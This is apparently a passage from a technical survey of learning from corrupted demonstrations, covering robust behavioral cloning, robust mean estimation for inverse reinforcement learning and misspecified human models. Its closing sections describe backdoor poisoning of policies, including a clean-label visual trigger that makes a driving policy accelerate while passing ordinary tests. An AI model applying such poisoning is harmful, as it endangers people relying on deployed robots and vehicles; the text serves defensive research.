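On a small grid, Hussein and colleagues combined two correct demonstrations with one adversarial demonstration. The method gave the adversarial one a weight of 0, and the policy reached 83% accuracy, compared with 100% without a bad demonstration. When a random demonstration replaced the adversarial one, accuracy was 92%. Random demonstrations are easier to detect because they raise the entropy so much, and the method could recognize them even when they outnumbered the correct ones. When adversarial demonstrations were in the majority, every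 method they tested produced a nearly random policy.

*Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, in which Hussein, Crowe and colleagues present a later version of the work, applies the method to tea-making with a real robot, where an adversarial demonstration might leave out the tea bag. The optimization problem is not convex, so the solver may not find the best weights. Neither version proves that the weights are correct under arbitrary corruption.

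### A classifier that tolerates wrong labels

The method of Tangkaratt and colleagues trains a classifier to separate good behavior from bad and rewards the learner for behavior classified as good. This avoids choosing a weight for each record in advance. The method requires interaction with the environment, so it cannot be used with archived data alone.

The classifier gives each state-action pair a score g, which is positive for good behavior. Let ℓ(g) be the loss if the pair's label is "good" and ℓ(−g) the loss if it is "bad". For a symmetric loss, ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) is a constant c. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^g), for example, has c = 1.

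To see why symmetry helps, suppose the classifier labels all the demonstrations "good", although a share ε of them is bad, and labels a comparison set "bad", although a share q of it is expert behavior. Since each wrong label costs c minus the loss under the right label, the total loss is

(1 − ε − q) · (loss with correct labels) + (ε + q) · c.

The last term does not depend on the classifier. As long as 1 − ε − q is positive, the wrong labels only rescale the loss, and the best classifier is the same as with correct labels. The log-loss does not have this property.

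The demonstrations must contain a larger share of expert behavior than the comparison set. This condition becomes harder to meet as the learner improves, because the comparison set includes the learner's own trajectories. If those trajectories make up half of the set and the learner becomes as good as the expert, the set's share of expert behavior, q, rises to one half, so more than half of the demonstrations must be good. The bad behavior can have any distribution, so the result is close to a guarantee under Huber contamination.

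However, the other half of the comparison set should consist of bad behavior, and no demonstrations have been labeled as bad. Tangkaratt and colleagues use two classifiers that provide provisional labels for each other, and the argument holds only if those labels are good enough. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that a symmetric loss does not guarantee reliable confidence scores and can be hard to minimize. Both problems could affect a method that generates its own labels.

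### Weights from a verified set

All the methods so far need the expert's behavior to stand out in the suspect data. With a verified set, the learner can instead ask how much a trajectory resembles behavior that is known to be good. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri assume that trajectories come from the mixture

p = (1 − ε) p_clean + ε p_bad,

which is Huber contamination of trajectories. If the learner knew both p and p_clean, it could give each trajectory τ the weight

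w\*(τ) = p_clean(τ)/p(τ),

and the weighted average loss over the suspect data would equal the average loss over clean data. For example, if half of the trajectories are bad and none of them could have come from the expert, each clean trajectory has weight 2 and each bad one has weight 0. In general, no weight exceeds 1/(1 − ε), because p is at least (1 − ε) times p_clean.

Since the learner does not know these probabilities, it trains a discriminator d(τ), a network that estimates the probability that τ comes from the verified set rather than the suspect data. The training uses equal numbers of trajectories from each. An ideal discriminator would output p_clean/(p_clean + p), so the ratio

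d/(1 − d)

would be exactly w\*. In the example, a clean trajectory gets d = 2/3 and therefore a weight of 2.

An overconfident discriminator could produce very large weights. With d = 0.999, one trajectory would count as much as 999 ordinary ones, so Pandian and Baheri clip the weights to between 0.001 and C = 2. The learner computes the weights once, then trains the policy by weighted BC on the suspect data, not on the verified set.

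### What the bound covers

Let L(π) be the average loss of π on clean trajectories and L̂(π) the weighted average that the learner computes from N suspect trajectories. Pandian and Baheri's main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π satisfies

|L̂(π) − L(π)| ≤ 2C · 𝓡 + B · C · √(2 log(2/δ)/N) + B · (1 + C)² · δ_d + B · E_clip.

The constant B is an upper limit on the log-loss of a whole trajectory. This limit exists only if every policy gives each recorded action at least some minimum probability. With the earlier minimum of 0.1% per action and H = 100, B is about 690.

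The 𝓡 in 2C · 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the policies in Π can fit pure noise in N trajectories. It is larger for more flexible policies and typically shrinks as 1/√N.

The term with √(2 log(2/δ)/N) is ordinary sampling error. With C = 2, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 trajectories, it is 17% of B, or about 120. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 99.9% at each step has a total loss of only 0.1 per trajectory, so the bound is much too loose to compare good policies at realistic sample sizes.

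The bound multiplies the discriminator's average error δ_d by (1 + C)², because the ratio d/(1 − d) changes quickly when d is close to 1. At C = 2 this factor is 9, so an average error of 0.05 adds 45% of B, and an error above 0.11 makes the bound useless. The size of the verified set affects the bound only through δ_d, and the theorem does not specify how many verified trajectories are enough.

The last term, E_clip, is the average amount by which clipping changes the ideal weights. It is zero if C is at least 1/(1 − ε) and no ideal weight is below 0.001. Bad trajectories that the expert would never produce violate the lower limit, but this adds at most 0.1% of B. The upper limit matters more. If good and bad trajectories do not overlap and ε is above one half, C = 2 is too small, and clipping adds

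B · (1 − C(1 − ε)).

This is 20% of B at ε = 0.6 and 60% at ε = 0.8.

Pandian and Baheri describe the bound as independent of the corruption rate ε, but for a fixed C this holds only up to ε = 1 − 1/C, which is one half for C = 2. A larger C extends the range but increases the other terms in the bound. At ε = 0.9, C must be at least 10. Compared with C = 2, a C of 10 raises the factor on the discriminator's error from 9 to 121, and the learner needs 25 times as many trajectories for the same sampling error. The proof also treats the weights as fixed in advance, although the discriminator learns from the same trajectories that it weights. Training the discriminator on a separate part of the data would solve this.

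The method may still work where the theorem gives no useful bound. In the example without overlap, clipping lowers the weights of all clean trajectories equally, so the best policy stays the same. At ε = 0.8 there are four bad trajectories for each clean one, but if each bad trajectory has a weight of 0.001 and each clean one has a weight of 2, the bad ones have only 0.2% of the total weight. Weights this far apart require an excellent discriminator.

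### Results when every trajectory is corrupted

Pandian and Baheri tested weighted BC on four simulated robots at corruption rates from 0.2 to 1.0. They report that it kept more than 80% of its clean-data reward at rates up to 0.6 and took only 4% longer to train than ordinary BC. At a rate of 1.0, with noise on the actions, its reward on HalfCheetah was more than 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary BC.

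At that rate, the training data contain no clean trajectories. The theorem assumes that the suspect data include everything the expert might do, which no longer holds. Weighting also cannot recover missing information. For example, if every training trajectory came from a driver who always turns the wrong way, no weighting would produce the right turn.

These corrupted trajectories did contain information about the expert, because the researchers made them by altering expert trajectories. They added noise centered on the expert's actions, slightly disturbed the states, shuffled the order of later states, or reversed the rewards. BC does not use rewards, and noise centered on the correct action partly averages out.

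The large advantage over ordinary BC is still hard to explain. If all trajectories are equally noisy, they should receive similar weights, and equal weights only rescale the loss, which has little effect with the optimizer that Pandian and Baheri used. The discriminator may have picked out the least damaged trajectories, or some other difference between the training runs may have mattered. At most, the results at 1.0 show that the method can use the expert behavior that remains in damaged demonstrations, not that it withstands arbitrary corruption of the whole dataset.

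The verified set was also large, at 20% of the expert trajectories. A team with that much clean data could run BC on it alone, but the experiments do not include this comparison, so we cannot tell how much the suspect data contributed.

### Repairing instead of discarding

A trajectory with one bad stretch may still have useful parts. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) splits each trajectory into two or three parts and compares each part with verified trajectories. It measures how often the two contain the same state-action pairs, and also their Fréchet distance, which is how far apart two paths are when one follows both in order. A classifier uses these two numbers to accept or reject each part, but the method keeps a rejected part if it earned nearly as much reward as a clean one. The method then trains a separate policy for each part of the task and chains the policies together.

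The method therefore needs rewards as well as verified trajectories. Dasgupta's theoretical results also rely on the rewards and do not bound the effect of the classifier's errors, so they do not guarantee robustness to arbitrary corruption. The classifier correctly classified 75% of full trajectories, 69% of half-trajectories and 71% of one-third trajectories.

The test used LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. In one case, the adversary altered 60% of the actions in 60% of the trajectories, starting near the end, and repair raised the median reward from −17 to 270. However, in 12 of the 27 cases where trajectories were split in two, the method rejected both halves of the altered trajectories. The reward after repair was 268.76 in all 12, presumably because training used only the verified trajectories. In the six cases where the method kept one half, rewards were between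 261 and 277, so the kept halves made no clear difference. In the remaining nine cases, the adversary altered only 30% of the trajectories, and ordinary cloning did well without repair.

Wang and colleagues go further and change the suspect records themselves. They train a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, on verified state-action pairs. To purify a suspect pair x, they first add random noise z,

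x̂ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z,

where ᾱ is between 0 and 1, and smaller values mean more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step and turns x̂ into a pair that resembles the verified ones. With a little noise, most of the original record survives, including its errors. With a lot of noise, the result is essentially a new sample from the diffusion model and can contain only what the verified set taught it.

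The method assumes that each suspect record is a perturbed version of a good one. If the perturbation has size ‖δ‖, Wang and colleagues prove that the purified record is, with high probability, within

‖δ‖ + terms that grow with the amount of added noise

of the good one. Unfortunately, this limit is smallest when no noise is added, which means no purification. The theorem therefore does not show that purification brings a record closer to the truth. It also offers no protection against a planted record that already looks plausible.

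The table gives some of Pandian and Baheri's results for BC, as average rewards. Every method except the one in the first results column had both the verified and the suspect data. The discriminator weights come from an earlier method that Pandian and Baheri call the closest to theirs.

| Suspect data | BC on verified set only | BC on all data | Likelihood weights | Discriminator weights | Purification |
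|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, strong action noise | 29 | −22 | 28 | −156 | 261 |
| HalfCheetah, weak action noise | −254 | 859 | 834 | 694 | 4,042 |
| Walker2D, weak action noise | −4 | 815 | 192 | 2,322 | 3,020 |
| Hopper, weak action noise | 320 | 3,090 | 2,883 | 1,140 | 1,825 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained demonstrator | −254 | 1,780 | 1,990 | 4,722 | 4,748 |

In these experiments, the verified set alone was far too small to learn from. Purification did best in most cases, but on Hopper it did much worse than ordinary behavioral cloning. Action noise damages every suspect trajectory, so there is little good data to weight more heavily, but purification can still change the data itself. When the demonstrator was a partly trained policy, weighting did about as well as purification.

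Purification is sensitive to the amount of noise. In the test with human demonstrations, Wang and colleagues treated the two best of ten trajectories as verified. At the best noise setting, purification succeeded in 86% of 50 attempts and discriminator weighting in 82%, a difference of two attempts. With a little more noise, purification fell to 74%, below ordinary BC. An imitation learner without rewards or success rates has no obvious way to find the best setting.

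### When most demonstrations are bad

As the earlier counting argument showed, even mostly bad data can narrow the choice of expert to a few candidates. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, call this list-decodable learning. The learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate, even if most of the data is arbitrary. They also study the semi-verified model, in which the learner uses a small trusted dataset to extract accurate information from a much larger untrusted one.

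For imitation with 90% bad trajectories, the counting argument gives a list of at most ten policies, but only if the policies never produce the same trajectory. More realistic lists contain policies that agree most of the time. Suppose there are k policies on the list, one is the deterministic expert's, and each of the others disagrees with the expert somewhere on at least a share t of trajectories. The chance that m verified trajectories fail to rule out all the wrong policies is at most

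(k − 1)(1 − t)^m.

With k = 10 and t = 10%, 50 verified trajectories bring this below 5%. Learning from verified trajectories alone requires ruling out every wrong policy in Π, which by the same formula takes 160 trajectories for a million policies and about 2,200 for 10¹⁰⁰. The untrusted data narrows Π to a short list, so the number of verified trajectories needed depends on the length of that list and not on the size of Π.

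Choosing what to verify reduces the amount of verification further. The learner can look for a situation in which two policies on the list disagree and ask a trusted person what to do there. Each answer rules out at least one policy, so nine answers are enough to narrow a list of ten to one. Verifying randomly chosen trajectories is much less efficient for rare situations. If a skid occurs in one trajectory in a thousand, the learner needs about 3,000 verified trajectories for a 95% chance of seeing a skid.

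Producing the list is the hard part. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues requires convex losses, which excludes neural networks, and none of the cloning methods above returns a list. A practical substitute would be to cluster the trajectories, train one policy per cluster and use the verified set to choose among the policies. This approach has no guarantee against an adversary who plants trajectories between the clusters.

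### Choosing a method, and what it may throw away

Trimming suits isolated, gross errors, such as an angle recorded in the wrong units, if every important state has many good records. It requires an upper limit on the share of bad records. Likelihood weights require no such limit and suit errors that are spread out, but they strengthen any wrong action that is more common than the right one. When bad demonstrations may agree with one another or form a majority, verification is worth the effort. If almost every trajectory is slightly damaged, discarding trajectories helps little, but purification is worth trying when there is a way to test the result.

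All these methods tend to discard correct demonstrations that look unusual. In the earlier example, 50 out of 10,000 driving recordings show a recovery from a skid. A learner that trims the worst-fitting 1% removes 100 recordings, and these may well include all 50 recoveries. The average loss on the remaining data improves, so the problem doesn't show up in the training statistics. These methods can also discard demonstrations from honest people whose behavior is merely uncommon, and they miss poisoned demonstrations that closely resemble good ones.

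A verified set helps only if it also includes unusual cases. Dasgupta's classifier compared demonstrations with verified trajectories, but when 30% of the demonstrations were altered, it would have discarded half of the usable material with trajectories split into two parts, and between 50% and 90% with three. The early parts of good flights looked suspicious because the flights started from different positions. The rewards corrected these mistakes, but without rewards a person would have to correct them.

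If reviewers have time to verify only a few records, they should therefore spend much of it on the ones the filter rejects. Reviewing the 100 rejected driving recordings takes 1% as much work as reviewing the whole dataset, and it would restore every skid recovery among them. The reviewers can then add the recoveries to the verified set, so that the next filter has examples of skids to compare with.

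## Learning a reward function from corrupted demonstrations

Cloning learns from individual records, but the classic methods of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infer the demonstrator's goal from an average over all the demonstrations. A few bad demonstrations can shift this average only by a limited amount, so the damage is easier to bound than under cloning's log-loss. But even a small shift can cause a large error in the inferred reward, and the error may go unnoticed until the learner acts in a new environment.

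### One average for all the demonstrations

Suppose d features describe everything that might matter in a task. For a driver, they could include the speed, the distance to the next car and whether the car is on the shoulder. Let φ(s, a) be the list of their values, each between 0 and 1, and let the reward be a weighted sum w·φ(s, a) with unknown weights w. The feature total of a trajectory τ is

f(τ) = φ(s₁, a₁) + γ φ(s₂, a₂) + γ² φ(s₃, a₃) + …,

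where the discount γ makes later steps count for less. The feature expectations F(π) of a policy are the average of f(τ) over the trajectories it produces. The expected return is then J(π) = w·F(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights are.

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng based apprenticeship learning on this fact in 2004. Their method estimates the expert's feature expectations by the plain average

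F̂ = (1/n) Σ f(τᵢ)

and looks for a policy whose own feature expectations are close to F̂. It can succeed without finding the right weights.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among the many rewards that fit by giving each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(w·f(τ)). In an environment without randomness, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

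w·F̂ − log Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(τ)) over all possible trajectories. The demonstrations affect this expression only through F̂, and the best w is the one at which the model's average feature total equals F̂.

Now suppose an adversary replaces 5% of the trajectories in a task with 25 features and γ = 0.9. Each entry of a trajectory's feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so replacing one trajectory can change its total by a Euclidean distance of at most 10√25 = 50. Replacing 5% of the trajectories can therefore move the average by up to 0.05 × 50 = 2.5.

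### Replacing the average with a robust mean

Discarding trajectories whose feature totals lie far from the rest misses some of the harmful ones when there are many features. Suppose the clean totals have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. With 25 features, a typical clean total is about √25 = 5 away from the mean. If 5% of the trajectories are bad, an adversary can place all their totals at distance 5 in the same direction. None of them is unusually far away, but together they shift the average by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. With 400 features, the typical distance is 20, and bad totals placed that far away shift the average by 1.

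Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain how to detect such outliers. Bad totals that deviate in random directions mostly cancel, so only those that deviate in the same direction shift the mean much, and they also inflate the variance in that direction. If a share ε of the data shifts the mean by δ, those records lie on average δ/ε away from it and add about δ²/ε to the variance. In the example with 400 features, the added variance is 1/0.05 = 20, compared with a clean variance of 1.

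Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, turn this observation into an algorithm called filtering. Let σ be an upper limit on the standard deviation of the clean data in any direction. For feature totals, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the totals.
2. Find the direction in which the totals vary most, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
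3. If the variance in that direction is at most 9σ², stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each total lies from the mean along that direction. Discard the totals beyond a random fraction of the largest distance, and return to step 1.

The random cutoff is more likely to be a large fraction than a small one, so on average the algorithm removes more bad trajectories than clean ones. It discards on the order of εn trajectories. The stopping rule works because a shift of δ would add about δ²/ε to the variance. If the variance is at most 9σ², then δ is at most about 3σ√ε, or 0.67 for σ = 1 and ε = 5%. Discarding clean trajectories can add an error of similar size.

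Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the error is of order σ√ε with probability at least 9/10. This bound has no factor of d, and given only a limit on the variance, no estimator can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The proof requires on the order of (d/ε) log d samples. Ignoring constants, this is about 1,600 trajectories for d = 25 features and ε = 5%, which is a lot of human demonstrations. The learner also needs σ as an input, and it cannot simply compute σ from corrupted data.

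Median-of-means extends to vectors. The learner averages the totals within each batch and takes the geometric median of the batch means, which is the point with the smallest sum of distances to them. At ε = 5%, a batch can hold only about six trajectories if most batches are to stay clean, and a clean batch mean is then about √(d/6) from the truth. The error grows like σ√(εd). To avoid the factor √d, the learner could look for a point that agrees with the scalar median-of-means in every direction, but the simplest algorithm for this checks a number of directions that grows exponentially with d.

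The table shows roughly how far each estimate can move when 5% of the trajectories are bad, ignoring sampling error. Except in the first row, the clean totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Estimate | 25 features | 400 features |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | up to 2.5 | up to 10 |
| Average after discarding distant totals | 0.25 | 1 |
| Geometric median of batch means | 1 | 4 |
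| Filtering | at most about 0.7 | at most about 0.7 |

With 25 features, discarding distant totals is good enough if the clean totals all lie at about the same distance from the mean, as they do for a bell curve. Filtering is worthwhile with hundreds of features or when the clean data are less regular.

In tests with 100 to 400 dimensions and 10% bad data, Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the errors of the plain average, pruning and the geometric median grew with the number of dimensions. Filtering was almost as accurate as averaging only the clean points. These tests used at least 100,000 samples, far more than most collections of demonstrations contain.

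Like trimming, filtering can discard rare but genuine data. In a test on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, it removed most of the false records the researchers had added, but also some genuine records from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the dataset.

### From the average to lost return

Let e be the distance between the estimated and the true feature expectations of the expert. If the learner picks the policy whose feature expectations are closest to the estimate, they lie within e of it, because the expert's own policy would achieve that. They therefore lie within 2e of the expert's, and

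lost return ≤ 2e · ‖w‖.

In the example above, with weights of length 1, corruption can lower the return by up to 5 if the plain average is used. With filtering, the loss is about 0.4 if σ = 1, again ignoring constants. The largest possible return is 50, when all 25 weights are equal.

Even the plain average over demonstrations limits how much corruption can hurt the learner. Every trajectory has a return between 0 and R, so replacing a fraction ε of them changes the average return by at most εR, whatever the reward weights are. A learner that knows the dynamics can choose the policy that minimizes the largest gap to the demonstrated return over all candidate weights. Apart from sampling error, that policy's return is at most 2εR below the expert's. An adversary who replaces trajectories can force a loss of εR on any method, so the plain average is within a factor of two of the best possible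 worst-case loss. Behavioral cloning with the log-loss has no comparable protection.

A robust mean therefore helps only when the clean trajectories vary little compared with their possible range. In the earlier roadworks example, one trip in nine passes roadworks on the left, so the feature "passes on the left" has a standard deviation of about 0.31. At ε = 10%, σ√ε is 0.1, which is no better than ε.

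### From the average to the reward

The inferred weights are much more sensitive than the return. Suppose each trajectory is a single choice between braking and not braking, with one feature that equals 1 for braking. Maximum-entropy IRL then sets

w = log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the share of recordings that show braking. If corruption lowers p from 99% to 94%, w falls from 4.6 to 2.8. If it lowers p from 50% to 45%, w falls only from 0 to −0.2. The same shift in the average changes the weight nine times as much in the first case, because the expert's behavior varies so little.

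With several features, a small error ΔF in the average changes the weights by about

Δw = C⁻¹ ΔF,

where C is the covariance matrix of the feature totals under the fitted model. In a direction with a variance of 0.01, the error grows a hundredfold. Such directions arise when features nearly always occur together. If everyone who drives slowly on the recorded roads also keeps to the right lane, the data hardly show which of the two the drivers value. The filter's guarantee depends on the largest variance in any direction, whereas the error in the weights depends on the smallest.

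Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² limits the change in the weights to ‖ΔF‖/λ, but it also pulls all the weights toward zero, even when the data are clean.

Each of these steps follows from known results, but no published IRL paper seems to prove the full argument from corrupted demonstrations to lost return or reward weights. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove the robust-mean step for general data. The step to lost return is the standard inequality of apprenticeship learning, and the step to the weights follows from the convexity of the maximum-entropy objective. IRL papers often use the plain average instead of a robust mean. For example, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) estimates feature expectations with a plain average and bounds only the sampling error.

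*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) gives the closest complete result, but it learns the reward from people's choices between two trajectories instead of from demonstrations. It assumes that an adversary has inspected the data and altered a share ε of the comparisons. The method robustly estimates the covariance of the feature differences between paired trajectories, rescales the differences so that every direction has similar variance, and filters out outliers. It then fits the reward to the 1 − ε share of the comparisons that the reward explains best, and passes the reward to a corruption-robust planning method.

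If the data cover every feature direction well, the lost reward grows almost in proportion to ε. Under weaker coverage conditions it grows like √ε or ε^(1/4). The first bound also contains a factor of H³, so at H = 100 it is informative only for ε below roughly 0.01%.

### Estimating reliability along with the reward

A learner can also estimate the reliability of individual demonstrations while it infers the reward. The sparse-noise model of Zheng and colleagues assigns each recorded action a reliability α between 0 and 1, which replaces β in the Boltzmann formula. The algorithm alternates between estimating each α with the reward fixed and estimating the reward with the α values fixed.

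When Zheng and colleagues replaced their long-tailed Laplace prior with a Gaussian one, the method became worse at both recovering the reward and detecting anomalies.

Their synthetic test used grid worlds in which 10% of the trajectories had an α of about 0.1 and the rest about 0.9, so the bad trajectories were noisier versions of the right behavior, as the model assumes. A more convincing test used taxi data from Shenzhen, covering about 500 road segments and more than 3,000 trips. In this test, 10% of the training trips were either detours or trips without a passenger. Drivers looking for passengers have a different goal, so their errors are not random. The method still predicted held-out passenger trips better than the Gaussian version and ordinary Bayesian IRL did.

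Zheng and colleagues do not prove a worst-case guarantee. A large group of coordinated demonstrations could pull the estimate toward their behavior and then appear reliable, as with likelihood weights in cloning.

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, 2021) addresses a different uncertainty, about which policy the demonstrator followed. An opponent may choose any demonstrator policy whose feature expectations equal the observed average, and the learner minimizes its worst-case loss. With the log-loss, the solution is maximum-entropy IRL. Other losses lead to other policies, and in a grid world, a loss based on the distance between positions gave the fewest wrong predictions.

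They also express the game in terms of how often each policy visits each state-action pair, so the number of variables grows in proportion to the numbers of states and actions instead of exponentially. With 5,500 states, training took 881 seconds, compared with 4,970 for an earlier method.

The method is robust to uncertainty that the average feature values don't resolve, but it assumes the average is correct. If planted trajectories shift the average, the opponent has to match the shifted value. Letting the opponent choose any feature expectations within a distance e of a robust mean would address this, and it amounts to adding a penalty of e‖w‖.

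The experiments did not include planted data either. On a simulated three-lane highway, the demonstrations came from a random policy that favored good actions. The method performed very well on the original road and on four new ones. Abbeel and Ng's method got worse with more examples, probably because the extra data made it clearer that the demonstrator was not optimal.

### When the assumed human model is wrong

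Inferring a reward always requires an assumption about how people's actions depend on it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much a slightly wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward. They measure the error in the assumption by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the true and assumed probabilities of the human's actions.

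Their negative result applies to any task with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model of human behavior, there is a human who behaves arbitrarily close to the model in every state and under every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half of its largest possible value.

They illustrate the construction with a single choice of a number between 0 and 1. A person with a parameter θ near 0 prefers low numbers, and one with θ near 1 prefers high numbers. Suppose the only recorded choice is 0.9. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices infers that θ is close to 1. But the person may have a strange habit that makes them, if their θ is below 0.001, a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number within a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval has width 10⁻¹², the habit affects only about one choice in a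 thousand, and the KL divergence is about 0.02. Yet to someone who knows about the habit, the recorded choice is overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, because the human's habit has to match the recorded data exactly. But an adversary who plants data can choose the records, while the human stays the same.

The positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature at least c, for both the true human and the model. Then

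average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence,

where the average on the right is over the states the human visits. Roughly, the condition means that an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter increases cannot become more attractive again later. For a maximum-entropy model, the curvature is the variance of the features, so a small c again corresponds to a poorly identified direction.

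Planted data usually violate this condition. If a fixed share of the records shows a planted action, the action's probability levels off at that share no matter how unattractive the reward makes it. A curve that levels off is not strongly concave.

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for two common biases, a false belief about how the environment works and too much weight on immediate reward. These bounds are too loose to rule out much. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 10 when the believed transition probabilities are off by a total of 0.01.

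The experiments are more encouraging. The researchers simulated people who underestimated randomness, cared too little about the future, misjudged the lander's thrust in LunarLander or were still learning the game. They also collected LunarLander flights from ten people and modeled them with behavioral cloning. In every case, a more accurate human model gave a more accurate reward, and small model errors did not cause large reward errors. However, each task had only one unknown reward parameter, so the experiments could not test how model errors are amplified when several features are hard to tell apart.

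### What dynamics add, and what a bad reward costs elsewhere

IRL uses knowledge of how actions change the environment, either from a model or from interaction. As the valve example showed, this knowledge can reveal an edited action that cloning would copy. IRL can also recover the correct action from what the expert did afterwards. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms at the first step and then earns its reward by staying in the correct one. Even if an adversary has overwritten the first action in half of the recordings, a learner that knows where each door leads can infer the correct door from the many steps the expert spent in the room behind it.

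A theorem by Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, suggests that this advantage is general. They assume that the learner knows the dynamics, so it can calculate how often each candidate policy visits each state-action pair. It can then run a Scheffé tournament like the one for distributions. If no candidate matches the expert exactly, the lost return is at most

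(3/(1 − γ)) · (distance from the expert to the closest candidate) + sampling error,

where the distance compares how often the two policies visit each pair. The theorem assumes clean data. But replacing a share ε of the pairs changes the observed frequency of any event by at most ε, so the same argument should give an extra loss of order ε/(1 − γ). When each step earns at most 1, this is a share of order ε of the largest possible return. Cloning can lose up to H times as much. If the whole reward depends on one action that leaves no trace, as with the valve, knowing the dynamics doesn't help.

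Without a model, the learner has to try out its policies. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that a learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere needs interaction to discover which of its unavoidable mistakes are serious. A robot that is less steady than its teacher, for example, may need a safer route. However, IRL has to solve reinforcement learning problems, which takes computation and can be unsafe on real equipment. Starting practice runs from states in the demonstrations saves much of this effort, but it also gives planted demonstrations some influence over where the learner practices.

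The other attraction of IRL is that a learned reward can carry over to a new environment, although a corrupted reward carries over too. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) report that their method learns rewards that still work after large changes in the dynamics. "Robust" in their title refers to these changes, not to bad demonstrations.

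Suppose the recorded roads have only one short stretch of gravel, and a driver who doesn't care about gravel would use it on one trip in a thousand. An adversary adds enough gravel trips to raise this to 1%. Maximum-entropy IRL then gives gravel a weight of log 10, about 2.3, even though gravel damages the car. On the recorded roads this does little harm, because the learned policy drives on gravel on only 1% of trips. In a region where every paved road has a gravel alternative, a planner that maximizes the inferred reward will choose gravel whenever the paved road has no other advantage. A cloned policy would probably turn onto gravel only occasionally.

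Planning with the wrong weights in a new environment lowers the return by at most the weight error ‖Δw‖ times the largest possible distance between two policies' feature expectations. That distance is 50 with 25 features and γ = 0.9, so an error of 0.2 can lower the return by up to 10. Hong and colleagues note that the lost return cannot be bounded without some knowledge of the new environment, because its dynamics may amplify even small errors in the reward.

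One precaution is to keep every reward function consistent with the data at the assumed corruption rate, then choose the policy whose worst-case return across those functions is highest. Mandal and colleagues do this for preference data that cover some directions poorly. In the gravel example, some plausible weights would be negative, so the planner would stay on the paved road.

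## Poisoning that shows only in chosen situations

In the gravel example, the planted trips did little harm on the recorded roads and much more in a region full of gravel. An adversary can create such a difference on purpose by planting a backdoor, an association that changes a policy's behavior only when a chosen signal is present. The signal could be a mark in a single camera image or a sequence of events over several steps. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a run-time defense for reinforcement learning, defines a backdoored policy as one that closely follows a clean policy when the signal is absent and shifts to behavior the adversary chose when it is present. Testing such a policy under ordinary conditions will therefore not reveal the backdoor.

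### A driving policy that passes its tests

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) consider an adversary who can edit the demonstrations but cannot control training or access the network's weights. After deployment, the adversary can place the signal in the policy's camera image a limited number of times.

The task was a simulated driving game with five possible actions, and the expert was an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers added a small visual signal to 2.31% of the images, all from moments when the expert accelerated, and left every recorded action unchanged. In ordinary driving, the poisoned policy scored an average of 838.99 over ten training runs, compared with 841.28 for a policy trained on clean data. The difference is about as large as its standard error. But when the signal was present, the poisoned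 policy accelerated 96% of the time, compared with 31% for the clean policy on the same images. With a less conspicuous signal, the poisoned policy still accelerated 80% of the time.

Ordinary return began to fall only when about a third of all images carried the signal. The gap at the 2.31% level is wider in an appendix, 833 against 861, but both figures have a spread of around 90.

Control over single actions does not always cause much damage. With 100 signals at random moments of a drive, the average return fell only from 833 to 795, probably because a moment of acceleration is harmless on most stretches of road. With the signals at selected moments, it fell below −4,700. The study tests one game and one small network, with no defenses, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

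Kalra and colleagues make several claims to be first. The narrowest, that nobody had studied poisoned cloning data with correct action labels, seems plausible. The broadest, that theirs is the first study of dataset poisoning in imitation learning, goes too far, because the median-of-means method RBC and the entropy-based weights of Hussein and colleagues already dealt with demonstrations that an adversary had altered or planted. *BACKDOORL* (2021) used behavioral cloning to build a backdoor into a game-playing policy, though the adversary trained that policy. *BAFFLE* (2022) hid backdoors in datasets for offline reinforcement learning, partly by falsifying rewards, which are not used in cloning.

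### Robots that take instructions

A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. It usually learns from demonstrations. *BadVLA* (2025) studied backdoors in these models about six months before Kalra and colleagues published their driving experiment, and several other papers followed.

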